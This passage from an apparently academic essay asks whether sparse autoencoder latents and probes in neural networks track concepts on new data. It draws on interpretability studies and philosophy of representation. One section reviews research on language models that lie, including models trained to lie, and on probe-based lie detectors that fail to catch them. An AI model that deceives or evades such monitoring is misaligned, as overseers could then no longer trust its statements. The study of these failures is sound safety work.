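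On this view, a feature generalises if the same direction, with the same threshold, keeps responding to the same property. A latent can fail this tracking test by responding when the property is absent (low specificity) or by not responding when it is present (low sensitivity). Researchers usually work out a latent's meaning by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but this only gives evidence about its specificity.

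### Latents that respond across languages and in images

The best evidence for the view comes from the same study. One of the dictionary's 34 million latents responds most strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, this latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

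Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It is active for a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third responds to functions that add numbers. It is also active for a function that calls another function to do the adding, but not when the other function multiplies.

Changing the latents' values had the effects these descriptions would suggest. When the researchers set the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to claim that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error latent made the model produce a false error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. The researchers had inferred the latents' meanings from texts that activated them, and the predictions also held in texts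 where the latents had been inactive, which is good evidence that the descriptions are roughly right.

These results would be hard to explain if the directions stood for particular strings of letters. But Claude 3 Sonnet had already been trained on images, so the photographs were new only to the dictionary. The experiment therefore shows that a direction found in text has the same content in images, but not that the network works well on data unlike its own training data. Templeton and colleagues also chose latents with straightforward meanings, and say they found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity. Some of their latents were narrower, such as those for Python syntax, which carried over to Java but not to more distant languages like Haskell.

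Anthropic's multilingual result also appears in another model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeats the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using publicly available SAEs. A latent in layer 18 responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changes the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

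The latent that gives the paper its title is in layer 29 of the same model. Its label is "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it is active for coffins too. When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. A latent labelled "Morocco" responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responds after "cup of" and "drank". It is active for a cup of poison but not for the word "coffee" by itself.

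A language model wrote these labels after reading texts in which each latent was active. Coffee is presumably a much more common subject than coffins, so the label and the truth agree on most texts, just as *dog* and *fluffy thing* agreed on the training photographs in the earlier example.

The layer-29 latent responds to "coff" as reliably in "coffin" as in "coffee", so a defender of directions can argue that the latent generalises perfectly and the label was wrong. This is fair, but it makes the view very hard to refute, since a defender can explain away any failure by changing the label afterwards. The tracking test is informative only if the researcher names the property before looking at the new data.

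Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of latents without using labels. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the latent and had it write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

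The low scores mostly reflect gaps in the latents rather than dissimilar new texts. When people compared new texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, they rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts.

Most latents did well on this test, and 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents in their sample because they were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining latents may well be simpler than average. The generated texts also imitate the originals closely, so this is a mild test of generalisation.

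### Searching for one latent that recognises answerable questions

A harder test also changes the kind of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to choose the best latents from dictionaries with 131,000 entries. They fitted only a scale and a threshold for each chosen latent, and trained ordinary linear probes on the whole activation for comparison. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents in layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%.

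They then applied the same latents and probes to four other datasets:

- Short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD. A few of the latents did as well as the probe.
- Yes-or-no questions about a passage. The latents did badly.
- Sets of equations, which are unanswerable if the last one contains an undefined variable. Several latents and the probe did well.
- Questions about the age of a person, who may or may not be a celebrity. A few latents did well and the probe did badly.

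Neither method was reliable, and results in layer 20 were generally worse. Using several latents together improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent elsewhere. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, so training consistently found one direction, even though that direction didn't work everywhere.

Layer 20 did contain good latents for several of the new datasets, but the SQuAD search had not picked them out. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search is at fault. Alternatively, the network may have no single property of answerability. An equation with an undefined variable and a question about an unknown person may have little in common except that researchers call both unanswerable. Each latent might then track its own narrower property well on all data. This would be of little practical help to someone monitoring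 a model in unfamiliar conditions, because finding the right latent for a new dataset took labelled examples from that dataset, which they would not have.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

If features are directions that the network itself uses, different SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs can find a unique and complete list of atomic features, meaning features that don't break down into simpler ones.

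A first reason for doubt is feature splitting. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This could be harmless if the larger dictionaries just add detail, but the divisions don't always make sense. In layer 18 of Llama, five latents have coffee-related labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that, across five lists of words that each fit one of the labels, the matching latent gave the strongest response for only two.

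Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from one to another, which they call stitching. For GPT-2, a small older language model, they used eight dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They classed a latent in a larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, while adding the others tended to increase it because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

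The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-latent dictionary has nothing like it. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger dictionary's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

Very large dictionaries have gaps as well. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. A concept was likely to have its own latent if its frequency in text was at least about one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. If that pattern holds, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such latents.

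### Latents that combine simpler latents

The latents in a large dictionary are often not atomic either. Suppose a network represents an object's colour and shape along separate directions, and there are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent every object using two of them, such as "blue" and "square", but a dictionary with nine can have a single latent for each combination, such as "blue square".

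The SAE's loss is lower when its latents represent the combinations. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 along directions at right angles, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty term. A single "blue square" latent pointing along their sum adds only the length of that sum, $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This holds even if the network always treats colour and shape separately. The choice of latents also affects generalisation, because if the SAE's training data contained no blue triangles, the dictionary of combinations would have no entry for one, while the dictionary of colours and shapes could describe it correctly.

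Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations like this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary. A latent for Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

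However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so some latents may well contain something their parts do not. The study also covered just two language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which is sensible but means abandoning the idea that the dictionary lists the network's own units.

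Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and it lists sensitivity to the random starting point among the known problems. So a latent that is claimed to generalise might not have appeared in another training run.

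### How the size of the dictionary changes the answer

To see what this means for the tracking test, suppose every mathematical text gives a reading of 2 along a general mathematics direction. In the old data, algebra texts also give a reading of 2 along a second direction, and geometry texts along a third.

A small dictionary has one mathematics latent, which is active when the general reading is above 1. A larger dictionary has an algebra latent and a geometry latent, each of which is active when the sum of the general reading and its own specific reading is above 3. New data written in an unfamiliar style might leave the general reading at 2 but reduce the specific readings to 0.5.

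| Text | Mathematics latent | Algebra latent | Geometry latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old algebra | 2, active | 4, active | 2, inactive |
| Old geometry | 2, active | 2, inactive | 4, active |
| New algebra | 2, active | 2.5, inactive | 2, inactive |
| New geometry | 2, active | 2, inactive | 2.5, inactive |

Two people describing the same activations would disagree: one using the small dictionary would report that the feature generalised perfectly, and one using the large dictionary would report that both features failed completely. The readings still separate algebra from geometry, and lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.2 would make both fine latents work again. So when a latent stops activating on new data, the network may still represent the property along the same direction.

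Coarse latents aren't always more robust than fine ones, because of a problem called absorption. If a dictionary has both a mathematics latent and an algebra latent, the sparsity penalty is lower when the mathematics latent stays off whenever the algebra latent is on. Suppose algebra makes up 10% of the mathematical texts in the old data and 80% in the new data. The mathematics latent will then respond to 90% of the old mathematical texts but only 20% of the new ones, even though neither the network nor the dictionary has changed.

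Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in seven types of SAE. Splitting and absorption would both produce this pattern, though the measurement doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a dictionary that does well on standard measures has found the network's features at all. They first made artificial activations from known directions, so they could check the answer. Each activation had 100 numbers and contained about 20 of 3,200 possible features. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents to match the number of possible features.

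When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the others recovered 7–9%.

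By the formula above, the typical interference in this artificial problem is about 0.44 of a feature's strength, compared with 0.26 for 160 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. TopK still succeeded in the first version, so the problem was solvable there. The other three SAEs rebuilt the activations fairly well but did not find the features that made them up.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

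| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of single latents as probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These close matches are less damaging than they look, because much of the good performance comes from a version that can still learn a great deal. Its decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma would typically have a similarity of 0.02.

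When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. In some settings, single latents were still as accurate as those of an ordinary SAE, with both scoring 0.70. The encoder could still learn, but even fixed random encoders scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

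The paper presents this as a criticism of the measures and not of SAEs in general, which seems right. None of these measures compares a latent's behaviour across different kinds of data. A latent that matches a property by chance on one dataset is not especially likely to match it on another, so ordinary SAEs might do much better than random ones in a study like the one on answerable questions. Still, going by the published comparisons, a latent's high score on familiar data is weak evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit.

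### Better dictionaries, curved features and weights

One reply is that these are faults of particular SAEs that better methods will fix. TopK's results in the artificial problem support this, since changing how the SAE enforces sparsity raised recovery from almost none of the features to almost all of them. But even the best method missed more than half of the features when some were rare.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose criteria for a better dictionary. Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concept missing, no latent idle, and only a few latents active at once. In hundreds of existing SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Averaging over all latents can therefore overstate the quality of the ones that matter most. Zhang and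 Wang also say that whether a latent stands for one concept can be settled only at a stated level of detail, so even a dictionary that met all their criteria would depend on the level someone chose.

Another reply is that some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues, whose work Leask and colleagues cite, found a group of latents in GPT-2 that represents the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, then Tuesday is at 51 degrees and Sunday is at −51 degrees, and both have a value of 0.62 along Monday's direction. The angle separates all seven days clearly, which no single direction does. Treating the two-dimensional plane as the feature solves this, and the tracking test is then whether the same angle still means Tuesday on new data. This keeps most of the original view but drops the idea that every feature has one number for its strength.

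A more radical proposal is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. This would write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any given input. The approach is attractive for studying generalisation because the weights stay the same when the data change, while a dictionary of activations depends on the texts used to collect them. But the choice of components may still depend on the data, and a component that computes something useful on familiar inputs could be irrelevant or harmful on new ones. Researchers would still have to test each component on new data.

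### The strong form of the hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a researcher at DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He rejects the claim that everything a network represents has its own direction, and he doubts that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If these two claims were true, a long enough catalogue of SAE entries, which Smith prefers to call "latents", would completely describe the network.

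Part of his argument is that making the catalogue longer doesn't necessarily improve our understanding, because a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct those activations perfectly but be useless for anything new. Some internal quantities may also have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but looking at the texts for which the counter is at 3 might never reveal what the counter does.

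His deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can have knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched thousands of continuations. We can observe the preference, and some internal state presumably records it, but there may be no state that represents the reason. If a language model's skill works like this, it could succeed or fail on new data without any direction's behaviour explaining the result.

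A defender could reply that chess programs have an explicit search procedure, and that Smith would be surprised to find a literal search procedure in a language model's weights. The example shows that knowledge of this kind is possible, but we need other evidence to know how common it is in language models. The London boroughs could be such evidence, because Claude 3 Sonnet can name them but the dictionary has no latents for many of them. But those latents could also be missing because the dictionary is too small, or because the model identifies a borough by combining several more general directions, as Templeton and colleagues suggest.

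## The view that features are concepts

We can judge whether a direction still works in a new photograph only by comparing it with some property of the photograph, and the activations alone don't determine which property. On the view that features are concepts, that property identifies the feature. A dog feature is whatever represents dogs, and it generalises if it still represents them correctly in new data.

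If features are concepts, we can compare them even when different neurons or directions represent them. The third neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the third neuron in another, but we can still ask whether both networks have a feature for dogs. We can ask the same about two layers of one network, or about a network before and after further training. We can also identify mistakes. No level of activation along a direction is wrong in itself, but if the direction represents dogs, strong activation on an image of a sheep is a mistake. A feature fails to generalise when such mistakes occur on new data, so we need to know what the feature represents to tell whether it has failed.

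### Two conditions for representing a concept

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids defining concepts and describes what they do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and having one enables a system to perform certain tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve problems she has never seen. She may manage positive numbers and fail with negative ones, so learning a concept comes in degrees. Freiesleben says that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

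- Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's prediction.

For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and the network can't add without it. These conditions are similar to the tracking and effect tests, although Freiesleben doesn't specify which data they must hold for.

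It is much easier to find units that are active when a concept is present than to establish what role those units play in the network. Network dissection matches single units in an image classifier with concepts. It takes the region of an image where a unit is most active and the region that people have marked as, say, an airplane, and divides the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. Freiesleben points out that even the best published examples score only about 30%, and that a score of 4% was enough to count as a match. Up to 37 units in one network counted as airplane units. When researchers removed units, the network's performance on individual classes fell by only about 8% on average, though it fell by 50% in one extreme case.

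Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, and some that people don't use, but don't store them in single units. He guesses that removing all 37 airplane units would also make little difference. But a group of units or a direction could still meet both conditions even if no single unit does.

### Concepts that can recombine

Freiesleben mentions that concepts combine with one another, but he leaves this out of his conditions. The philosopher Gareth Evans considered it essential, and in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he proposed the generality constraint: anyone who can think that *a* is F, and who has the concept of being G, must also be able to think that *a* is G, provided the combination makes sense. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the soup is salty can also think that the soup is hot. This is a stricter sense of "concept" than the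 one given by Freiesleben's two conditions.

A detector can be reliable and still be a concept only in the looser sense. Suppose the training images show red cars and blue boats, and a network learns one detector for each. The red-car detector works in any weather and from any angle, and without it the network never outputs "red car". It therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions. But if we show the network a blue car, neither detector responds. The network has no state for a blue car, although its training images included many blue things and many cars.

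Another network might learn separate directions for colour and shape. A blue car would then activate these directions at familiar strengths but in a new combination, which a suitable readout could use. The two networks could give identical answers for every red car and every blue boat, including new ones.

The stricter sense is therefore more useful for predicting how a network will handle unfamiliar combinations. It is also harder to test, because it concerns what the whole system can represent, and no single part can satisfy it. Evans meant this requirement as a condition on thought and held that perception can have content without meeting it. So the red-car detector can still have content even though it isn't a concept in the stricter sense.

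### Properties that coincide in training

Whichever sense we use, we still have to work out which concept a network has. Freiesleben describes a method that finds a direction by comparing pictures that show a concept, such as *basketball*, with pictures that don't. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for *orange* instead. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that any limited set of examples leaves this kind of ambiguity. A network that sorts airfields from hangars may appear to have learned the concept of an airplane when it actually responds to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

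Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows how general the problem is. In the version that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) discuss in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so past observations fit both the prediction that emeralds will be green in 2031 and the prediction that they will be blue. They give a similar example for neural networks, in which the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog. A network could fit this data perfectly by learning to tell cats from dogs, or by learning a rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

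If the network then mistakes cats for dogs whenever the pixel is yellow, we can say either that its cat feature failed or that its feature for "cat if the pixel is red, dog if it is yellow" worked perfectly. We can always redescribe a failure this way, as we could with the coffee latent, so "some feature generalised" is true of every network and therefore uninformative.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the disjunction problem, for theories on which a mental state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose someone sees a cow in bad light and thinks "horse". Both horses and cows in bad light cause this thought, so on these theories its content would be *horse or cow in bad light*, and the person would have made no mistake. Fodor's solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that cows cause the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows didn't.

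This suggests an experiment on the classifier from the first section, in whose training photographs all the dogs were fluffy and nothing else was. Researchers could edit the photographs so that some dogs lose their fur and others keep it but look less like dogs. If only the loss of fur weakens the direction's response, its response to dogs depends on its response to fluff, and *fluffy thing* is the better description of its content. But the experiment separates only the properties that somebody thought to vary, and others will still coincide.

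### Three theories of what fixes the content

Three philosophical theories of what gives a state its content lead to different answers about the fluffy dogs.

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), started from correlation. A signal carries the information that something is a dog if, given the signal, the thing is certain to be a dog. To allow for mistakes, Dretske said that the correlations during learning fix a state's content, so later responses can be wrong. But in the classifier's training data the direction is equally well correlated with dogs and with fluff, so those correlations don't determine whether it means *dog* or *fluffy thing*. If we count correlations across all data, it means *fluffy thing*, and responding to sheep is never an error.

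Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) argues that what a signal represents depends on its function. Frogs snap at small dark moving specks. Snapping helped their ancestors survive when the speck was food, so on her account the frog's signal represents food, even though a pellet can trigger it. For a classifier, training takes the place of evolution. Training preserved the direction because it helped the network answer "dog" when there was a dog, so the direction represents *dog* and misrepresents sheep when they activate it.

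Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) argues that a state's content is the correlation that best explains how the system succeeds at its task, given how later processing uses the state. If the readout turns the direction straight into the answer "dog", the content is probably *dog*. If the network first combines the direction with separate states for snouts and ears, *fluffy* better describes what the direction contributes.

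| What fixes the content | Content of the direction | Strong response to a sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the training data | Undecided | Undecided |
| Correlation in all data | *Fluffy thing* | Correct |
| Function | *Dog* | Mistake |
| Use, when the direction alone decides the answer | *Dog* | Mistake |
| Use, when the network combines it with other cues | *Fluffy thing* | Correct |

Function gives the classifier a standard it can fail to meet, as any solution to the disjunction problem must, but that standard comes from the people who labelled the photographs. Nothing in the network or the training images favours *dog* over *fluffy thing*, so knowing that the content is *dog* doesn't help us predict the response to a sheep. Correlation across all data predicts it only because someone has already measured the response to sheep. None of these theories lets us infer from training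 behaviour alone how a feature will behave on new data. They are more useful for deciding in advance what would count as a failure.

### Truth probes and negated sentences

Researchers have tried harder to show that a feature represents truth than to show that one represents any other concept. If a language model has an internal state that represents whether a statement is true, researchers could read that state with a probe and compare it with what the model writes, which would help catch lies.

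Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a language model about 6,000 statements on six subjects, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained probes to tell the true statements from the false ones. Each probe did fairly well when tested on a subject it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. They also negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

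| Statements | Original form | Negated | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the probes also trained on the original forms of the test statements and on negated statements from the other subject.

About half of the negated statements were true, so 37% is worse than guessing. A probe for truth should get about 82% of the negated statements right. If it ignored the word "not", it would get nearly all of its previous right answers wrong and score about 18%. The real probes scored between these two figures. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the original statements but not in slightly different ones.

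Many properties could fit that description, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" and "commonly believed". Collecting more data can rule out some of these, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so *true* and *true as far as the labellers know* coincide in any dataset with correct labels. The two can differ when the labellers don't know whether a statement is true, and those are the interesting cases for a lie detector.

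Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by giving a probe pairs of statements, $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If the probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises the average of

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second pushes one of them towards zero, which prevents the probe from answering 50% every time. But a probe can also minimise both terms by detecting "this sentence contains no negation", and this is what Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly found. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for the original statements and 0.035 for the negated ones, and accuracy was 55%.

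Burns and colleagues tried to remove the grammatical difference by rescaling the activations, and a better method of rescaling might succeed. Even then, coherence couldn't single out truth, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

Even a probe that tracked truth everywhere would not show that the model itself represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use the state, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Their example is an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. Reversing his predictions would give accurate forecasts, but those forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he acts on his original predictions.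 Harding's first two conditions resemble Freiesleben's two. Her third responds to the disjunction problem, since a state that can't be wrong isn't representing anything.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

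$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both types of statement. The direction $t_P$ does so for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones.

If a probe sees only affirmative statements, $p$ is always +1, and the natural direction for it to learn is the sum $t_G+t_P$. The gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is

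$$2\,(t_G+t_P)^{\top}(t_G-t_P) = 2\left(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If the two directions have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gets them backwards. Suppose the directions are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 1.2. The gap is then 4.88 for affirmative statements, which would give good accuracy, and −0.88 for negated ones, which would give accuracy slightly below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this pattern, although with a different model and more complicated probes.

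In Llama 3 8B, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher along $t_G$ than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. Bürger and colleagues also report that $t_G$ works for subjects missing from its training data, for statements joined by "and" or "or", and for statements in German. They found similar pairs of directions in Gemma and Mistral models. Their full classifier, which they trained only on simple factual statements, detected lies in more realistic situations with 94% accuracy.

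They call $t_P$ a "polarity-sensitive truth direction". The product $\tau p$ is +1 exactly when the statement would be true without the word "not", so $t_P$ can be described more simply as tracking whether the underlying claim is true, for example whether Bhopal is in India, regardless of negation. The same measurements can therefore be read as a truth feature failing completely on negated sentences, or as a feature for the underlying claim working on both affirmative and negated sentences.

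The direction $t_G$ comes closer to meeting the generality constraint. The truth of a negated sentence depends on both the underlying claim and the negation, and $t_G$ reflects the result. Its success with "and" and "or" suggests that it isn't specific to negation. The model also has to use the state. Williams and colleagues note that Marks and Tegmark collected new data in response to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, then took steps to show this use with interventions.

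### Lies that models tell when prompted and lies they learn

Later work gives less support for a universal direction. Orgad and colleagues found that their error-detecting probes, discussed in an earlier section, did not carry over well to other datasets, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up in which Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief, and treat them as matters of degree.

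Whether a statement is true is also different from whether the model is lying. Williams and colleagues point out that a speaker can say something false without lying, for instance in a joke, in fiction or while playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines role play, along with spurious correlations, as a source of failure in these detectors.

*Did You Lie* compares lies that a prompt asks for with lies that training has made habitual. The researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they still believed something different from what they said. They tested four detectors, including two activation probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's words. When a prompt told the models to lie, more capable models were easier to catch. When training had taught them to lie, both probes and the classifier did much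 worse.

One possible explanation for the drop in performance is that the detector learned to recognise the instruction to lie. A model prompted to lie follows that instruction while saying something it takes to be false, so the detector would appear to detect lies until the instruction was removed. But training a model to lie may also change how it represents truth, so that the original feature no longer tracks it. The drop is compatible with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could fit new probes to the models that learned to lie and check whether the old direction still tracks truth in statements those models only read.

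### A theorem about rules that use few features

A common response to grue is that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Aaronson and colleagues make this precise by counting the features of the input that a rule depends on. Suppose there are $n$ features, and the correct rule $f$ and the learned rule $h$ each depend on at most $k$ of them. Let $A$ be the set of features that either rule depends on. Their theorem concerns new data on which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training, while everything else may change completely. For some constant $C$, if the number of training examples is at least

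$$m = C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the new data. Here $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way using a fixed choice of $k$ features.

The proof uses the fact that whether $h$ and $f$ disagree about an example depends only on the features in $A$. These features have the same distribution in both datasets, so the two rules disagree equally often in both, and a standard result for data from a single distribution gives the bound. The term $k\log n$ appears because we don't know which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, only doubling when that number goes from a thousand to a million.

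The condition on $A$ covers the features that the learned rule uses, which seriously restricts the theorem. Suppose the background always matches the bird in training. "Answer from the bird" and "answer from the background" both fit the data and both use one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the bird. If the network picks the background, $A$ contains both features, and their joint distribution differs in the new data, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The same is true of *dog* and *fluffy thing*.

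A second version of the theorem allows the distributions over $A$ to differ. It requires roughly $1/r$ times as many examples, where $r$ is the smallest ratio between an event's probability in training and its probability in the new data, ignoring events that are rare in the new data. If images with mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the new data, $r$ is 0.1, so the network needs about ten times as many. The mismatched images now rule out relying on the background, as long as the network can recognise the birds perfectly.

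With imperfect detectors, the guarantee can become useless. For this case Aaronson and colleagues prove that the error on new data is at most

$$\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon$$

where opt is the lowest training error any rule can reach, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total of training error and new error for a single rule. In the earlier example with two detectors, suppose a rule may use only one of them. The background detector has the lowest training error, 5%. The bird detector is wrong 10% of the time on both datasets, so $\lambda$ is 20%. The detectors disagree on 14% of the training data and 50% of the new data, so $r$ is 0.28. The bound is then about 89%, while the rule's actual error is 50%, the same as guessing.

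### Whether sparsity answers Goodman

The theorem works better for grue itself. Aaronson and colleagues describe each object by the time $t$ and a feature $e$ that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" needs only $e$. The grue rule gives the same answers before some time $T$ and the opposite answers afterwards, so it needs both $e$ and $t$. Limiting rules to one feature therefore excludes the grue rule.

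Goodman anticipated this kind of reply. Suppose a learner receives, instead of $e$, a feature $e'$ that equals $e$ before time $T$ and $1-e$ afterwards. For this learner the grue rule needs only $e'$, while the ordinary rule needs $e'$ and $t$. Which rule uses fewer features therefore depends on the features the learner starts with. Aaronson and colleagues explicitly assume that the world comes to us through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. Their theorem explains why a learner with sensible features can generalise, but not what makes those features sensible.

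A second set of theorems removes part of the dependence on the starting features by replacing "depends on few features" with "depends on few directions in the input space", so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This is useful for neural networks, which mix their inputs in the first layer. But the change from $e$ to $e'$ flips a feature after a certain time, which no linear change of coordinates can do, so Goodman's reply still works.

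The assumption is sometimes reasonable in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained simple linear models on census data from California, where people had already supplied meaningful features such as age and hours worked. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and were then tested in Texas. As they went from using about 100 of the 711 columns to about 700, their accuracy on the training data kept rising, from 87.6% to 88.1%, while their accuracy in Texas fell from 86.8% to 77.3%. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and generalisation, but doesn't check the theorem's conditions.

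An image classifier receives pixels, and no rule for recognising dogs depends on only a few of them. The theorem could apply to the features in one of the classifier's later layers, where a rule for dogs might well be sparse. But the network learned those features from its training photographs, and if all the dogs in those photographs were fluffy, it may have a feature for *fluffy thing* and none for *dog*.

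## The view that features are causal variables

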